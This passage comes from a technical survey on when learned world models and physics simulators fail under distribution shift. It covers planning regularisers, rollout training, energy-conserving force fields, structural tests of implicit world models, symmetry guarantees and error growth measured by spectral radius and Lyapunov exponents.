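|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | Both nearly perfect | Both nearly perfect |
| 10 | Observation prediction better | About equal |
| 15 or 20 | About equal | Latent prediction better |
| 25 | Latent prediction better at most levels | Latent prediction better at most levels |

The noise level appears only in the observation model's loss, so raising it makes that model's task harder without changing the latent model's. This reasonably imitates video with a busy background, but it doesn't show that latent prediction handles noisier input better. The planner makes a new short plan after every action, so a task with 25 decisions doesn't require a 25-step rollout, and the longer tasks don't directly test the bound's factor T. The multi-step bound also assumes that the current observation and action determine the next observation exactly, which the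 random numbers make impossible.

### Two regularisers with the same target

*VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) mainly proposes a score for predicting planning success, but it also changes one term in LeWorldModel's loss and tests the result under new conditions. It replaces SIGReg with VISReg, which pushes the latent vectors towards the same bell curve but has separate penalties for centre, scale and shape. To compute the shape penalty, VISReg projects a batch of latent vectors onto random directions, sorts the values along each, and compares them with the values a bell curve would give.

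Both models trained only on Push-T's T-shaped block. Wu and colleagues tested them on six other shapes (an L, a Z, a plus, an I, a small t and a square), which look different and move differently when pushed. To create the test, they replayed the original expert actions with each new shape and took goals 25, 50 or 75 steps ahead on the resulting paths. The table gives planning success in percent.

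| Regulariser and batch size | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg, 128 | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 61.8 ± 1.1 | 44.3 ± 1.2 |
| VISReg, 128 | 77.4 ± 1.0 | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 41.8 ± 1.3 |
| VISReg, 256 | 82.0 ± 0.7 | 62.2 ± 1.2 | 44.3 ± 1.2 |
| VISReg, 512 | 82.0 ± 0.7 | 62.0 ± 1.1 | 45.6 ± 1.1 |
| Random actions | 10.1 | 7.3 | 3.0 |

At the shortest horizon, SIGReg is ahead by 1.7 points when batch sizes are equal, but VISReg is ahead by 2.9 points with a batch of 512. Doubling VISReg's batch from 128 to 256 raised its success by 4.6 points, so batch size mattered more than the choice of regulariser. At 50 steps, the regularisers differ by only 0.2 points at their best batch sizes.

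Wu and colleagues conclude that a closer match to the target distribution improves OOD planning, since a larger batch lets VISReg compare the latent vectors with a bell curve more precisely. This is plausible, but a larger batch also makes each update less noisy and, if the number of passes through the data stays the same, reduces the number of updates. The table gives SIGReg's results only at 128, which Wu and colleagues describe as its best batch size, so we can't compare VISReg with SIGReg at 256 or 512.

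Reweighting VISReg's three penalties had a far larger effect, though the only test was on a familiar task, in which a jointed arm reaches for a target. The success rate fell from 78% with equal weights to 12% with four times as much weight on shape as on either centre or scale. The shape-heavy weights had improved VISReg's image classification, from 32.1% to 35.1% on a dataset with many rare categories. A bell curve minimises the loss under both sets of weights, so knowing the target distribution would not have shown which model could plan.

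Their results also show that a small evaluation can easily exaggerate an improvement. On the usual single set of test episodes, VISReg reached 97% in Two-Room, ten points above LeWorldModel's published result. On three new sets, VISReg scored 92% and LeWorldModel scored 90%.

### Unequal variances

Equal variance in every direction may be a poor target for planning. Suppose that in the training data a block's horizontal position has a standard deviation of 10 cm and its vertical position one of 2 cm. To give both the same variance, the encoder has to divide the horizontal position by 10 and the vertical position by 2. A plan that leaves the block 4 cm to the side of the goal then has a latent distance of 0.4, while a plan that leaves it 2 cm too high has a distance of 1, so the planner chooses the sideways error even though it leaves the block twice as far from the goal.

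Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, prove a general version of this. For a linear encoder with equal latent variances, the squared latent distance between a state x and a goal g is proportional to

(x − g)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − g)

where Σ is the covariance of the training states. Directions in which the training states varied little get the most weight. This does no harm if some plan reaches the goal exactly, because the distance is then zero under any weighting. When every plan falls short, the planner has to trade one error against another and may choose badly even if the simulator predicts perfectly.

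They tested the theory on a small two-dimensional system with a nonlinear encoder and unreachable goals. Reducing the noise by a factor of 30 greatly reduced prediction error, but the planner's regret, measured here as the normalised extra distance resulting from its choice, stayed near 0.16, close to the theory's prediction of 0.1607. In this system, the objective and the training data together were enough to predict the planner's regret.

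AnisoWM lets training choose a different target variance for each latent coordinate, with the largest at most twice the smallest. It had higher planning success than LeWorldModel in all four test environments: 93% against 87% in Two-Room, 89% against 86% in the reaching task, 97% against 96% in Push-T and 79% against 74% in the cube task. It also ranked recorded action sequences more accurately. In Two-Room, its planning cost put 64.6% of pairs in the right order, compared with 57.5% for LeWorldModel and about 50% expected by chance. Both models faced the same test episodes, but leads of one to six points could shrink on new episodes, as VISReg's lead in Two-Room did.

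All four tests used the standard tasks, so they do not contradict Wu and colleagues' finding on new shapes. A latent distribution can be closer to a bell curve and still have unequal variances. The variances AnisoWM learns may not be useful, because in the linear theory, training gives more variance to directions that are easier to predict, which may not be the ones that matter for the task. Testing AnisoWM on the six block shapes would be an obvious next experiment.

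### Adding physical quantities to the loss

A more direct way to change a representation is to reward the network for encoding particular quantities. Liao and Cao's additional outputs could not do this, because they trained them on a simulator whose weights were already frozen. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained the simulator and the probe together on the game Flappy Bird:

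loss = prediction loss + λ · (squared error of the linear probes)

The player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. The simulator is a recurrent network that receives 180 distances to the nearest obstacles, compressed to eight numbers, and predicts the next eight numbers. The probes read the bird's height, vertical speed and rotation from the hidden state. Raising λ from 0 to 64 lowered both the probe error and the prediction loss on training and test data. A simulator trained with λ = 64 predicted about as well as one twice its size trained without the probes.

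In this experiment, training with the probe term made the hidden state easier to read, even for quantities that were not in the loss. Without the term, those quantities were no easier to read than from an untrained network.

To measure drift, Zahorodnii cut the simulators off from the game at a chosen moment and let them continue on their own predictions. The training games came from a skilled player program that occasionally acted at random. The probe loss reduced drift in rollouts that began between pipes, both in games by this player and in games in which the bird flapped at random. It did not reduce drift in rollouts that began as the bird passed through the pipes, which Zahorodnii suggests is because events there are less predictable.

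Random flapping takes the bird into less familiar situations, so the benefit extended beyond the training policy. But the benefit was similar under both policies, so it may come from better prediction everywhere. The probe loss also made training more stable. Among networks with 256 hidden units, 62.5% completed 500 passes through the data with the probe loss, compared with 10% without it. A third group trained to report meaningless quantities would have helped show whether the physical content of the probes mattered or only the extra training signal.

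### Training the decoder on rollouts

The decoder of a latent simulator usually trains on latent states that are at most one step away from a real observation. During a rollout, it has to decode latent states that are many steps away and may look quite different. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, correct this mismatch by adding a term to the loss:

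(1/K) Σ ‖D(ẑ(t+k)) − u(t+k)‖², for k = 1 to K

Here ẑ(t+k) is the latent state after k steps of rollout, D is the decoder and u(t+k) is the true observation. The experiments used rollouts of K = 128 steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves. Each observation was the wave's height at 64 points. The score was the time until the error reached half of the system's normal variation. The new term increased this from 3.87 to 6.97 time units (about 39 to 70 steps) without adding any parameters. It also improved the score in all ten preregistered configurations.

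The test waves came from the same equation as the training waves, so the only shift was self-induced. The added term changed both the latent states and the decoder. After 3.9 time units, the rollout's distance from the correct latent state was 0.33 with the term and 0.39 without it, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between unrelated states. At a distance of 0.3, the decoder's error was 0.28 with the term and 0.38 without it. Shah and Shrestha could not determine how much of the improvement came from each change.

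A simulator that was also trained on its own rollouts but predicted observations directly reached 7.00 time units. On this system, including rollouts in training mattered, but predicting latent states instead of observations brought no advantage. That fits Cui and colleagues' account, since these observations contain no unpredictable background for an encoder to discard. Both simulators fell well short of a reservoir computer, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output layer. It reached 73 time units, although it started from 50 true observations instead of one.

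The advantage was less clear in control. When Shah and Shrestha reduced the training data for a pendulum task to 50%, 25% and 10%, the new term improved the total reward by 745, 1,072 and 396 points. But less data had also meant fewer weight updates. With the number of updates held constant, the new term changed the reward by only +3, +13 and −18 points, which suggests it had mostly helped the simulator learn in fewer updates.

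### Forces from an energy

Chemists simulate materials by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step and repeating. Accurate quantum calculations are slow, so neural networks often replace them. A network can output the forces directly, or it can output a single energy E, from which the software calculates the forces as

F = −∇E

Forces calculated this way are conservative, which means that moving the atoms around any closed path takes no net work. Directly predicted forces are not guaranteed to be conservative. Suppose an atom circles a point under a spring-like pull, and the network adds a sideways push along the direction of motion equal to 1% of the pull. The error measured on single predictions would be only 1%, but the push adds about 6% to the atom's energy on every lap, so the energy doubles in about 11 laps.

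In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) compared both methods in the same architecture, eSEN. They trained it on a large set of inorganic materials, then ran 81 simulations of materials outside the training distribution. They also tested variants that still derive the forces from an energy, but a less smooth one.

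| Variant | Force error on familiar data (meV/Å) | Energy conserved in new simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Forces from an energy | 43.96 | Yes |
| Forces predicted directly | 43.62 | No |
| From an energy, limited number of neighbouring atoms | 44.11 | No |
| From an energy, abrupt cutoff at the edge of an atom's neighbourhood | 44.69 | No |

Predicting forces directly gave the lowest force error in this table, but the resulting simulations drifted in energy. Limiting the number of neighbours hardly affects the force error, but it makes the energy jump when one atom replaces another on the list of nearest neighbours. A simulation that moves in finite steps does not conserve energy across such jumps. Deriving forces from an energy function therefore conserves energy in simulation only if that function is smooth.

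This comparison concerns the form of the network's output more than its loss. The effect of output form on in-distribution error also depended on the data. For organic molecules, the force error was 10.98 meV/Å with direct prediction and 6.36 meV/Å with energy-derived forces, so ordinary testing would have revealed a difference between the two.

Fu and colleagues then asked when a low test error leads to accurate physical properties. Across models in general, lower energy error went with better predictions of which materials are stable. For thermal conductivity and vibrations, which depend on how the forces change as atoms move, test error was more closely related to accuracy among the models that conserved energy. They suggest checking energy conservation first and then comparing test errors. Checking energy conservation on new materials tests a model under distribution shift, and it is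 convenient because measuring energy drift does not require the true trajectories.

A simulation can conserve energy and still be wrong. A pendulum network that has learned −(g/L)θ conserves the corresponding energy perfectly, at 90 degrees as well as at 10, but swings with the wrong period. Models that predict forces directly also differ in how soon they fail. In *How simple can you go?* (2025), every constant-energy simulation with a direct-force transformer eventually became unstable, while Orb-v2, another direct-force model included to examine behaviour outside the training data, failed even in short simulations.

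Direct prediction remains popular because calculating the gradient makes each step take two to three times as much computation, according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026). *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) describes a compromise that uses direct forces at every step and corrects them with energy-derived forces every few steps. A simulator's reliability can therefore depend on how it is run as well as how it was trained.

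### Predicting from the objective alone

In May 2026, a researcher published predictions based on the training objective, then tested them by training small transformers to predict the next token in a sequence. The researcher hypothesized that such a model encodes a feature if and only if it needs the feature to predict the next token.

The first test used paths through mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the researcher predicted that the starting cell would fade from the activations late in the path. The researcher expected a probe for the starting cell to be at most 0.10 more accurate than one on an untrained model, but it was 0.15 more accurate. The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow for features that attention copies from the input, and tested it on logs of requests to a web server. The weaker hypothesis correctly predicted that the model would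 encode the size of the first request. It also predicted that the model would not encode a running count of large responses, but a probe for the count outperformed the untrained control by 0.29, or by 0.22 after the researcher controlled for position in the sequence.

These failures concern representation only, since the researcher did not test the models under new conditions. They may also reflect a wrong judgement about what the task requires. A session with many large responses so far may well continue differently from one with few, and the count would then help predict the next token. But a forecaster would have the same difficulty judging what the task requires. Brodjian and colleagues' causal states have a similar limit, since a trained model may keep more information than an ideal predictor needs.

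Predicting behaviour from the objective is harder still, because models with the same objective can behave very differently. Changing the random seed was enough to cause this in the parentheses models of Li and colleagues. Architecture can also matter. When Shah and Shrestha widened the latent state from 16 to 48 numbers, the prediction time fell from 3.00 to 2.27 time units under the standard objective but rose from 4.20 to 5.67 with rollout decoding.

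The objective alone is therefore not enough to predict how a particular simulator will fail. It can give a reason to expect one kind of simulator to do better than another on average, as with rollout decoding, but stronger predictions need more information. Some depend on the network's structure. If a network derives its forces from a smooth energy, we can predict that it will nearly conserve that energy on new materials, whatever the loss, provided the time steps are small enough. To predict regret, Kang, Oh and colleagues needed the covariance of the training states, the reachable states and the task's own measure of distance, besides the objective. They could calculate what training would produce because their system was simple. Nobody can yet do that calculation for a model such as LeWorldModel, so a forecaster has to examine the trained network.

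## Does a structured representation carry over to new conditions?

A forecaster can examine whether a network tracks the system's state consistently. A good simulator should allow the same futures after any two histories that lead to the same state, and tell apart histories that lead to different states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned these requirements into tests for networks that predict sequences of symbols, such as driving directions.

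### Same place, same future

Suppose a network learns to give directions in a small town. A driver can get from the station to the market by going east and then south, or south and then east. The same turns are legal from the market whichever route the driver took. If the network allows "east" after the first route but not after the second, it treats one place as two, which Vafa and colleagues call a compression error.

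Suppose the only way out of both the market and the school is east, but the turn after that must be north from the market and south from the school. A network that confuses the two places still gives a legal next turn at both. Its mistake, called a distinction error, appears one turn later, when it allows "east, north" from the school.

The sequence "east, north" separates the market from the school, because it is legal from one and illegal from the other, and no shorter part of it does so. For a pair of places, the two distinction scores are

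recall = share of the truly separating sequences that the network accepts from the first place and rejects from the second

precision = share of the network's own separating sequences that truly separate the places

The network accepts a sequence if it gives every turn a probability above a threshold, normally 0.01. If two histories end in the same place, the same sequences are valid after both. Compression precision is therefore 1 if the network accepts the same sequences after both histories and 0 if it accepts any sequence after only one of them.

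These tests can expose errors that a check of the next move misses. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, but its distinction recall is zero.

The pendulum network from earlier sections passes the compression test automatically. Its input is the current angle and velocity, so two histories that reach the same state give it the same input. It still fails at 90 degrees because it learned the wrong law for how that state changes.

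### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and trained transformers to predict the next direction on routes through it. Each route begins with its origin and destination. One training set contained only shortest paths. A second contained shortest paths computed after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

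They then forced detours by replacing some of the networks' chosen turns with random legal ones that still left a way to reach the destination. Without detours, between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% replaced |
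|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Routes in the shortest-path training set average about 41 symbols. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of such routes would include a detour, and 31% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths failed. A single detour therefore often seems to have been enough to make this network give an illegal direction. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

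The rate of legal next turns did not distinguish the three networks. The random-walk network scored highest on the probe, but a gap between 91% and 99% does little to predict one between 8% and 100%. The gap in distinction scores is about as large as the second.

This is still weak evidence that the scores predict robustness. The comparison includes only three networks, and the random-walk network had about 30 times as many training routes as the shortest-path network and 17 times as many parameters. Random walks also contain many odd turns, so detours are fairly familiar to a network trained on them. The training data could explain both the scores and the results with detours. A better test would compare networks that differ only in their random seeds, as Li and colleagues did with parentheses.

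Low recall doesn't necessarily mean that the network's map is wrong. A network that has learned shortest paths perfectly gives almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, so it rejects many routes that the true map allows. This should affect compression less, because the shortest route from an intersection to the destination doesn't depend on how the driver got there.

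A poor compression score need not lead to failure. The random-walk network treated equivalent histories differently in half of the cases but still handled almost every detour. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map they drew from correct routes, with errors added at random at the same rate, was much closer to the real one. The network's errors were therefore not just random, though they rarely stopped it from completing a route.

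Compression precision is also very strict. If a turn has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other, the pair scores zero because the threshold lies between the two values. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends this work with a test that uses adversarial sequences and needs no such threshold.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two did about equally well on legal moves and probes, but only the synthetic-game network also did well on the structure tests. It played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the championship network failed at once. Here too, the more robust network had the more varied training data.

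All these tests can forecast failures without data from detoured routes, but they need the complete true rules and a finite set of states. They therefore only work for a system that someone already understands. Using them on a continuous simulator would also require a standard for how similar two predicted futures must be to count as the same.

### What a network learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a trained network learns when given a new task. They used what they call an inductive-bias probe, which, unlike most probes, changes the network's weights instead of reading frozen activations. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data.

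In the town example, we could label the market 1 and the school 0, train the network further on a few labelled histories, and see which labels it gives to other histories. If the network organises histories by place, it should give a 1 to any route to the market. Vafa and colleagues repeat this with many random labellings and calculate two scores. The first is high if histories with the same state get the same predictions, and the second if histories with different states tend to get different predictions.

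In their main experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After this training, its predictions were often similar for orbits with very different states and different for orbits with similar states.

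They also trained it to output the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. After training on force magnitudes from 10,000 systems, its predictions on five samples of systems led to five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One formula was the cosine of a cosine of the planet's mass and didn't include distance at all. A reference model that received the true state recovered the correct law from every sample.

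On Othello, the transformer's first score was 0.70 after training on games and 0.71 when it started from random weights, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its second score was 0.62 after training on games and 0.84 from random weights. In four other architectures, training on games raised the first score and lowered the second. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that have the same legal next moves. When they trained a network to output the board, even its wrong boards often had the right set of legal moves.

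Networks with better scores were also better at learning three new Othello tasks, including reporting which colour has more tiles. But the games in these tasks were familiar, so the scores may not predict how well a network performs on unfamiliar games.

### Frozen or fine-tuned?

Internò and colleagues argue that this further training, called fine-tuning, damages the representation it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of estimating the force, using 50 test sets from outside the training distribution.

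| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning changed the activations in the network's deeper blocks so much that their similarity to the originals fell below 0.2, where 1 means no change. The strongest correlations of individual neurons with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while those with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning on stars of different masses would show how much of the damage comes from the data rather than the method.

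The correlation of 0.91 for the frozen network is an optimistic estimate, because Internò and colleagues chose which block to probe by its performance on the same 50 test sets. The formula they extracted from the probe also differs from Newton's law. It contains 1/r², but adds it to a leftover function of the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses.

A probe may also be able to read the force from any network that predicts positions well. For three positions separated by a short time step Δt,

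x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1) ≈ (F/m) Δt²

The left side is a weighted sum of positions, and the right side is proportional to the force on a planet of mass m. So a network that keeps two recent positions and accurately predicts the next one has nearly everything a linear probe needs to read the acceleration, whatever rule the network used. Kepler's ellipses imply the same accelerations as Newton's law, although Kepler had no law of gravity. Reading the acceleration with a probe therefore doesn't show whether the network had learned more than Kepler's description of orbits, which is what Vafa and colleagues asked.

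Both sides may be right, because they are measuring different things. The force can be readable from the frozen network even if the network doesn't rely on it when learning a new task. Fine-tuning can also damage useful features because the new output layer starts with random weights, so a poor result afterward doesn't prove that the original network lacked them.

A network's weights stay frozen during a rollout, so damage from fine-tuning would not be a reason to expect the rollout to fail. Even if the force can be read from the frozen network, the network may not use it in its predictions, so the rollout could still fail. Researchers could test whether either measurement predicts OOD rollout errors by training many orbit networks, scoring each in both ways, and comparing the scores with rollout errors around stars heavier than any in training.

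The network's design may be part of the problem, because it predicted each coordinate as one of 7,000 discrete values and had access to a long history. Internò and colleagues cite concurrent work in which transformers learned Newtonian physics almost perfectly when they predicted continuous positions, were trained with added noise and received only a short history.

### What symmetry guarantees

Engineers can also build structure into a simulator before training. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) studies equivariant simulators, whose predictions transform in the same way as their inputs. For example, rotating the scene and the actions rotates the predicted future by the same angle.

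Suppose every push in the training data is towards the east. One push moves a puck 8 cm east, so the true displacement is (8, 0), but the simulator predicts (7, 1). The error is (−1, 1), which is about 1.4 cm long. If the whole scene is turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, the push is towards the north and the true displacement is (0, 8). A rotation-equivariant simulator has to predict (−1, 7), the old prediction turned by 90 degrees. Its error is (−1, −1), again about 1.4 cm, even though the training data contains no pushes to the north. An ordinary network doesn't have this constraint, so it could predict almost anything for the northward push.

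The same holds for longer rollouts, because the rotated prediction becomes the next input and the simulator rotates its next prediction too. Wang's theorem states that

error after T steps (rotated start, rotated actions) = error after T steps (original start, original actions)

For a structured representation to carry over to rotated scenes, the encoder and the predictor must both be equivariant, the real system must have the same symmetry, and rotating the scene must not change distances in the latent space. Checking these conditions for a few basic transformations also covers every combination of them. For instance, checking the 90-degree turn also covers 180 and 270 degrees.

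This is a forecast, since it predicts the error for northward pushes without any data about them. But it predicts only that the error will be the same as for eastward pushes, so a simulator that is bad at those will be equally bad at northward ones. It also assumes that the puck's real motion rotates with the scene, which nobody can verify by examining the network. If the table slopes to the south, for example, that assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

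Gravity has the same effect on the pendulum. A swing to the left mirrors a swing to the right, so a network with this mirror symmetry is as accurate at −10 degrees as at 10. No rotation turns a 10-degree swing into a 90-degree one, because gravity always points down. Symmetry therefore does not help with the shift that makes the pendulum network fail.

Without symmetry, a guarantee can still rest on a limit to how steeply the true rule changes, but Wang shows that such a guarantee holds only a short way beyond the training data. The pendulum's acceleration changes by at most g/L per radian, and 90 degrees is 1.4 radians beyond the 10-degree swings. Given only this limit and the acceleration at 10 degrees, the acceleration at 90 degrees could differ from that at 10 degrees by up to 1.4g/L in either direction, which is 1.4 times the true size of the acceleration at 90 degrees.

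### Testing the guarantee

Wang tested the guarantee on Push-T, keeping the block away from the walls because they would break the symmetry. The simulators trained on scenes within 50 degrees of one orientation. Over ten-step rollouts, the equivariant simulator's error was the same at every orientation. Ordinary networks with up to 16 times as many parameters were about as accurate within the training range, but outside it their errors were 2.1 to 3.9 times as large as the equivariant simulator's.

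Wang made the new orientations by rotating recorded scenes, so the error in this test was bound to be equal. Equal error was less certain in a planning test in the Push-T physics engine, where the engine determined what happened. The error in the block's final angle was still the same at every orientation when the planner was also equivariant. With an ordinary network, the error was 1.6 to 3.6 times as large outside the training range as inside it.

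An ordinary network can also have nearly equal errors inside and outside the training range if it is trained on rotated copies of the data. In Push-T, its error outside the range was 0.93 to 1.02 times its error inside when trained with the copies, and 1.84 to 2.75 times without them. Built-in symmetry gives equal errors without extra data, and this is known before any test.

A simulator can have the same error at every rotation and still be inaccurate. On simulated three-dimensional point clouds, the equivariant simulator's error was about 0.57 at every rotation, more than twice the ordinary network's error within the training range. At rotations outside that range, the ordinary network's error was between 0.43 and 1.09, so the equivariant simulator had no clear advantage even there.

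Real systems are often only roughly symmetric. Wang simulated a particle in a round bowl and then gradually made the bowl oval. With the round bowl, the equivariant simulator's error outside the training range was 68 to 320 times smaller than an ordinary network's. As the bowl became more oval, this advantage shrank and eventually reversed, because the simulator imposed a symmetry the system no longer had.

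If the symmetry is only approximate, the guarantee also holds for a limited number of steps. Suppose a rotation causes a mismatch of 0.001 in the latent state, and the system's dynamics double it at every step. If the tolerance is 0.1, the guarantee lasts six steps, and halving the initial mismatch adds only one more. With exact symmetry, the error is the same in every orientation for any number of steps, though in a chaotic system it will soon be large. Errors in conserved quantities can grow more slowly. If each step of the rollout changes the energy by at most η, the energy is off by at most Tη after T steps, even when the rest of the predicted state is badly wrong.

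### Agreement between models

If several independently trained models represent new inputs in the same way, they may have learned the same physics, but the similarity alone does not show this. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. They gave many of the models the same structures and measured, for example, whether structures close together in one model's last hidden layer were also close together in another's.

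On materials like those in most of the atomistic models' training data, the models with lower energy errors had representations closer to those of the best model, UMA Medium. The weaker models' representations differed from one another. Training data affected similarity more than architecture did. Versions of eSEN, the architecture from Fu and colleagues' comparison, had representations closer to those of a different architecture trained on the same data than to those of eSEN trained on other data.

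On unfamiliar molecules, almost all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. Architecture now mattered more than training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the representations collapse and lose features needed to describe large, complex molecules. The models' errors make this plausible, but agreement alone shows only that the representations contain the same information, not how much. The researchers also averaged each model's activations over all the atoms in a molecule, so some of the agreement may reflect only which elements the molecule contains.

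The result also depends on the measure of agreement. Measures of overall structure showed more agreement on unfamiliar molecules than on familiar ones, while a measure based on nearest neighbours showed less. High overall agreement can therefore occur with good predictions on familiar inputs or bad predictions on unfamiliar ones, so interpreting it requires knowing which kind of input the model was given.

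Looking for such a collapse is a shift test because it needs molecules of the new kind, though it doesn't need the slow quantum calculations that would give their true energies. A forecast would have to use agreement on familiar structures to predict errors on unfamiliar ones. In one suggestive case from Edamadaka and colleagues, MACE-OFF predicts the energies of small molecules well but represents them differently from the other strong models. On a broader set of molecules, it does substantially worse than Orb V3, whose representations resemble those of the better models. The two models also differ in size and training data, so this case can't show that the unusual representation was a warning sign.

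Comparing models' predictions can't expose an error that all the models share. Twenty pendulum networks that have all learned the linear rule will agree at 90 degrees, and all will be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because at most one of two conflicting predictions can be right. Networks that learned different nonlinear rules can disagree widely at 90 degrees. Running them at that angle is enough to show the disagreement, without a recording of a real pendulum, but it doesn't show which network to trust.

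## Can sensitivity to small errors predict when a rollout will diverge?

Two simulators with the same one-step error can stay accurate for very different lengths of time, because one may shrink the errors that a rollout feeds back into it while the other amplifies them. Researchers can measure this sensitivity to small errors on the frozen model without knowing the true trajectory, so it is a natural candidate for predicting when a rollout will diverge.

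### How errors build up

Let f be the simulator's one-step prediction and P the true rule. Suppose the true state is x and the rollout has reached x + e, where e is the error so far. The simulator predicts f(x + e), while the true next state is P(x). Adding and subtracting f(x) gives

next error = [f(x + e) − f(x)] + [f(x) − P(x)]

The first bracket is the old error after it has passed through the simulator. The other bracket is the one-step error d. If e is small, the first bracket is close to J e, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that relates a small change in the current state to the change in the predicted next state. So

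e(n+1) ≈ J e(n) + d(n)

Ordinary one-step training reduces only d and leaves J free, whereas training on rollouts, as Shah and Shrestha did, acts on both.

With a single state variable, J is just a number a. If a and d stay constant and the rollout starts from the true state, the error after n steps is

e(n) = d (aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1)

Take a one-step error of 0.004 and count the rollout as failed when its error reaches 0.5.

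| Growth per step (a) | Failure with a one-step error of 0.004 | Failure with a one-step error of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Never, since the error stays below 0.08 | Never, since the error stays below 0.04 |
| 1 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
| 1.05 | Step 41 | Step 54 |
| 1.5 | Step 11 | Step 12 |

Halving the one-step error doubles the number of steps before the rollout fails if existing errors neither grow nor shrink, but adds only one step if they grow by half at each step. The formula is least reliable near the error level that counts as failure, because the error is no longer small there.

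### Spectral radius and Lyapunov exponents

With many state variables, a simulator can shrink errors in some directions and amplify them in others. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J leaves unchanged, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which J multiplies an error in that direction. (Complex eigenvalues describe errors that also rotate.) The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value:

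ρ(J) = max |λᵢ|

For a frictionless pendulum hanging near the bottom, the spectral radius is 1. With a one-metre rod and a 0.01-second time step, it is about 1.03 near the upside-down position, so a small error there doubles in about 22 steps.

The Lyapunov exponent measures growth along a whole trajectory instead of at one state. For a small initial error v, it is the long-run average

λ = lim (1/n) ln(‖J(n−1) … J(1) J(0) v‖ / ‖v‖)

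A positive exponent means that small errors grow exponentially, and if the system's motion is also bounded, the system is chaotic. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) estimates a learned model's exponent with a standard procedure. The procedure multiplies error vectors by the model's Jacobians along a rollout, rescales them repeatedly and averages the logarithms of their growth. The paper discards the first 1,000 steps so that the rollout can settle.

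When the spectral radius is below 1 and each step adds some error, a simulator's errors settle at a fixed level, such as the 0.08 in the table. *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* (2026) uses the radius as its criterion for collapse and neglects the one-step error, on the assumption that training has made it small. With that error left out, errors vanish whenever the radius is below 1.

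A simulator that shrinks every error gets the physics of a chaotic system wrong. Nearby states of a chaotic system move apart, so an accurate simulator has to separate them too. A simulator that shrinks every error would bring rollouts from different starting states together, until its predictions no longer depended on the starting state.

An error can grow for several steps even when the spectral radius is below 1. Suppose J has rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.5), and therefore eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. An error of 0.1 in the second variable grows to about 0.5 after one step, 0.7 after two and 0.76 after three before it starts to shrink. By then the rollout has passed the failure level. If the simulator instead adds a new error of 0.004 to the second variable at every step, the accumulated error settles at about 0.4, ten times what the one-variable formula gives for a growth factor of 0.9.

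Growth can also last indefinitely if the Jacobian changes from step to step. For example, one step might move the second variable's error into the first and multiply it by 4, and the next might move it back and multiply it by 4 again. Both steps erase all other error. Each Jacobian has a spectral radius of zero, but alternating them increases the remaining error 16-fold every two steps.

For chaotic systems, Wang gives an estimate of how long a rollout stays useful:

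T ~ (1/λ) ln(tolerance / one-step error)

Here λ is the true system's exponent. The estimate ignores constant factors and assumes that every small error grows or shrinks at a definite rate. It implies that the useful rollout length increases only with the logarithm of one-step accuracy. Wang also cautions that a small one-step error keeps the rollout close to some true trajectory for a time but does not guarantee that the learned model has the right exponent.

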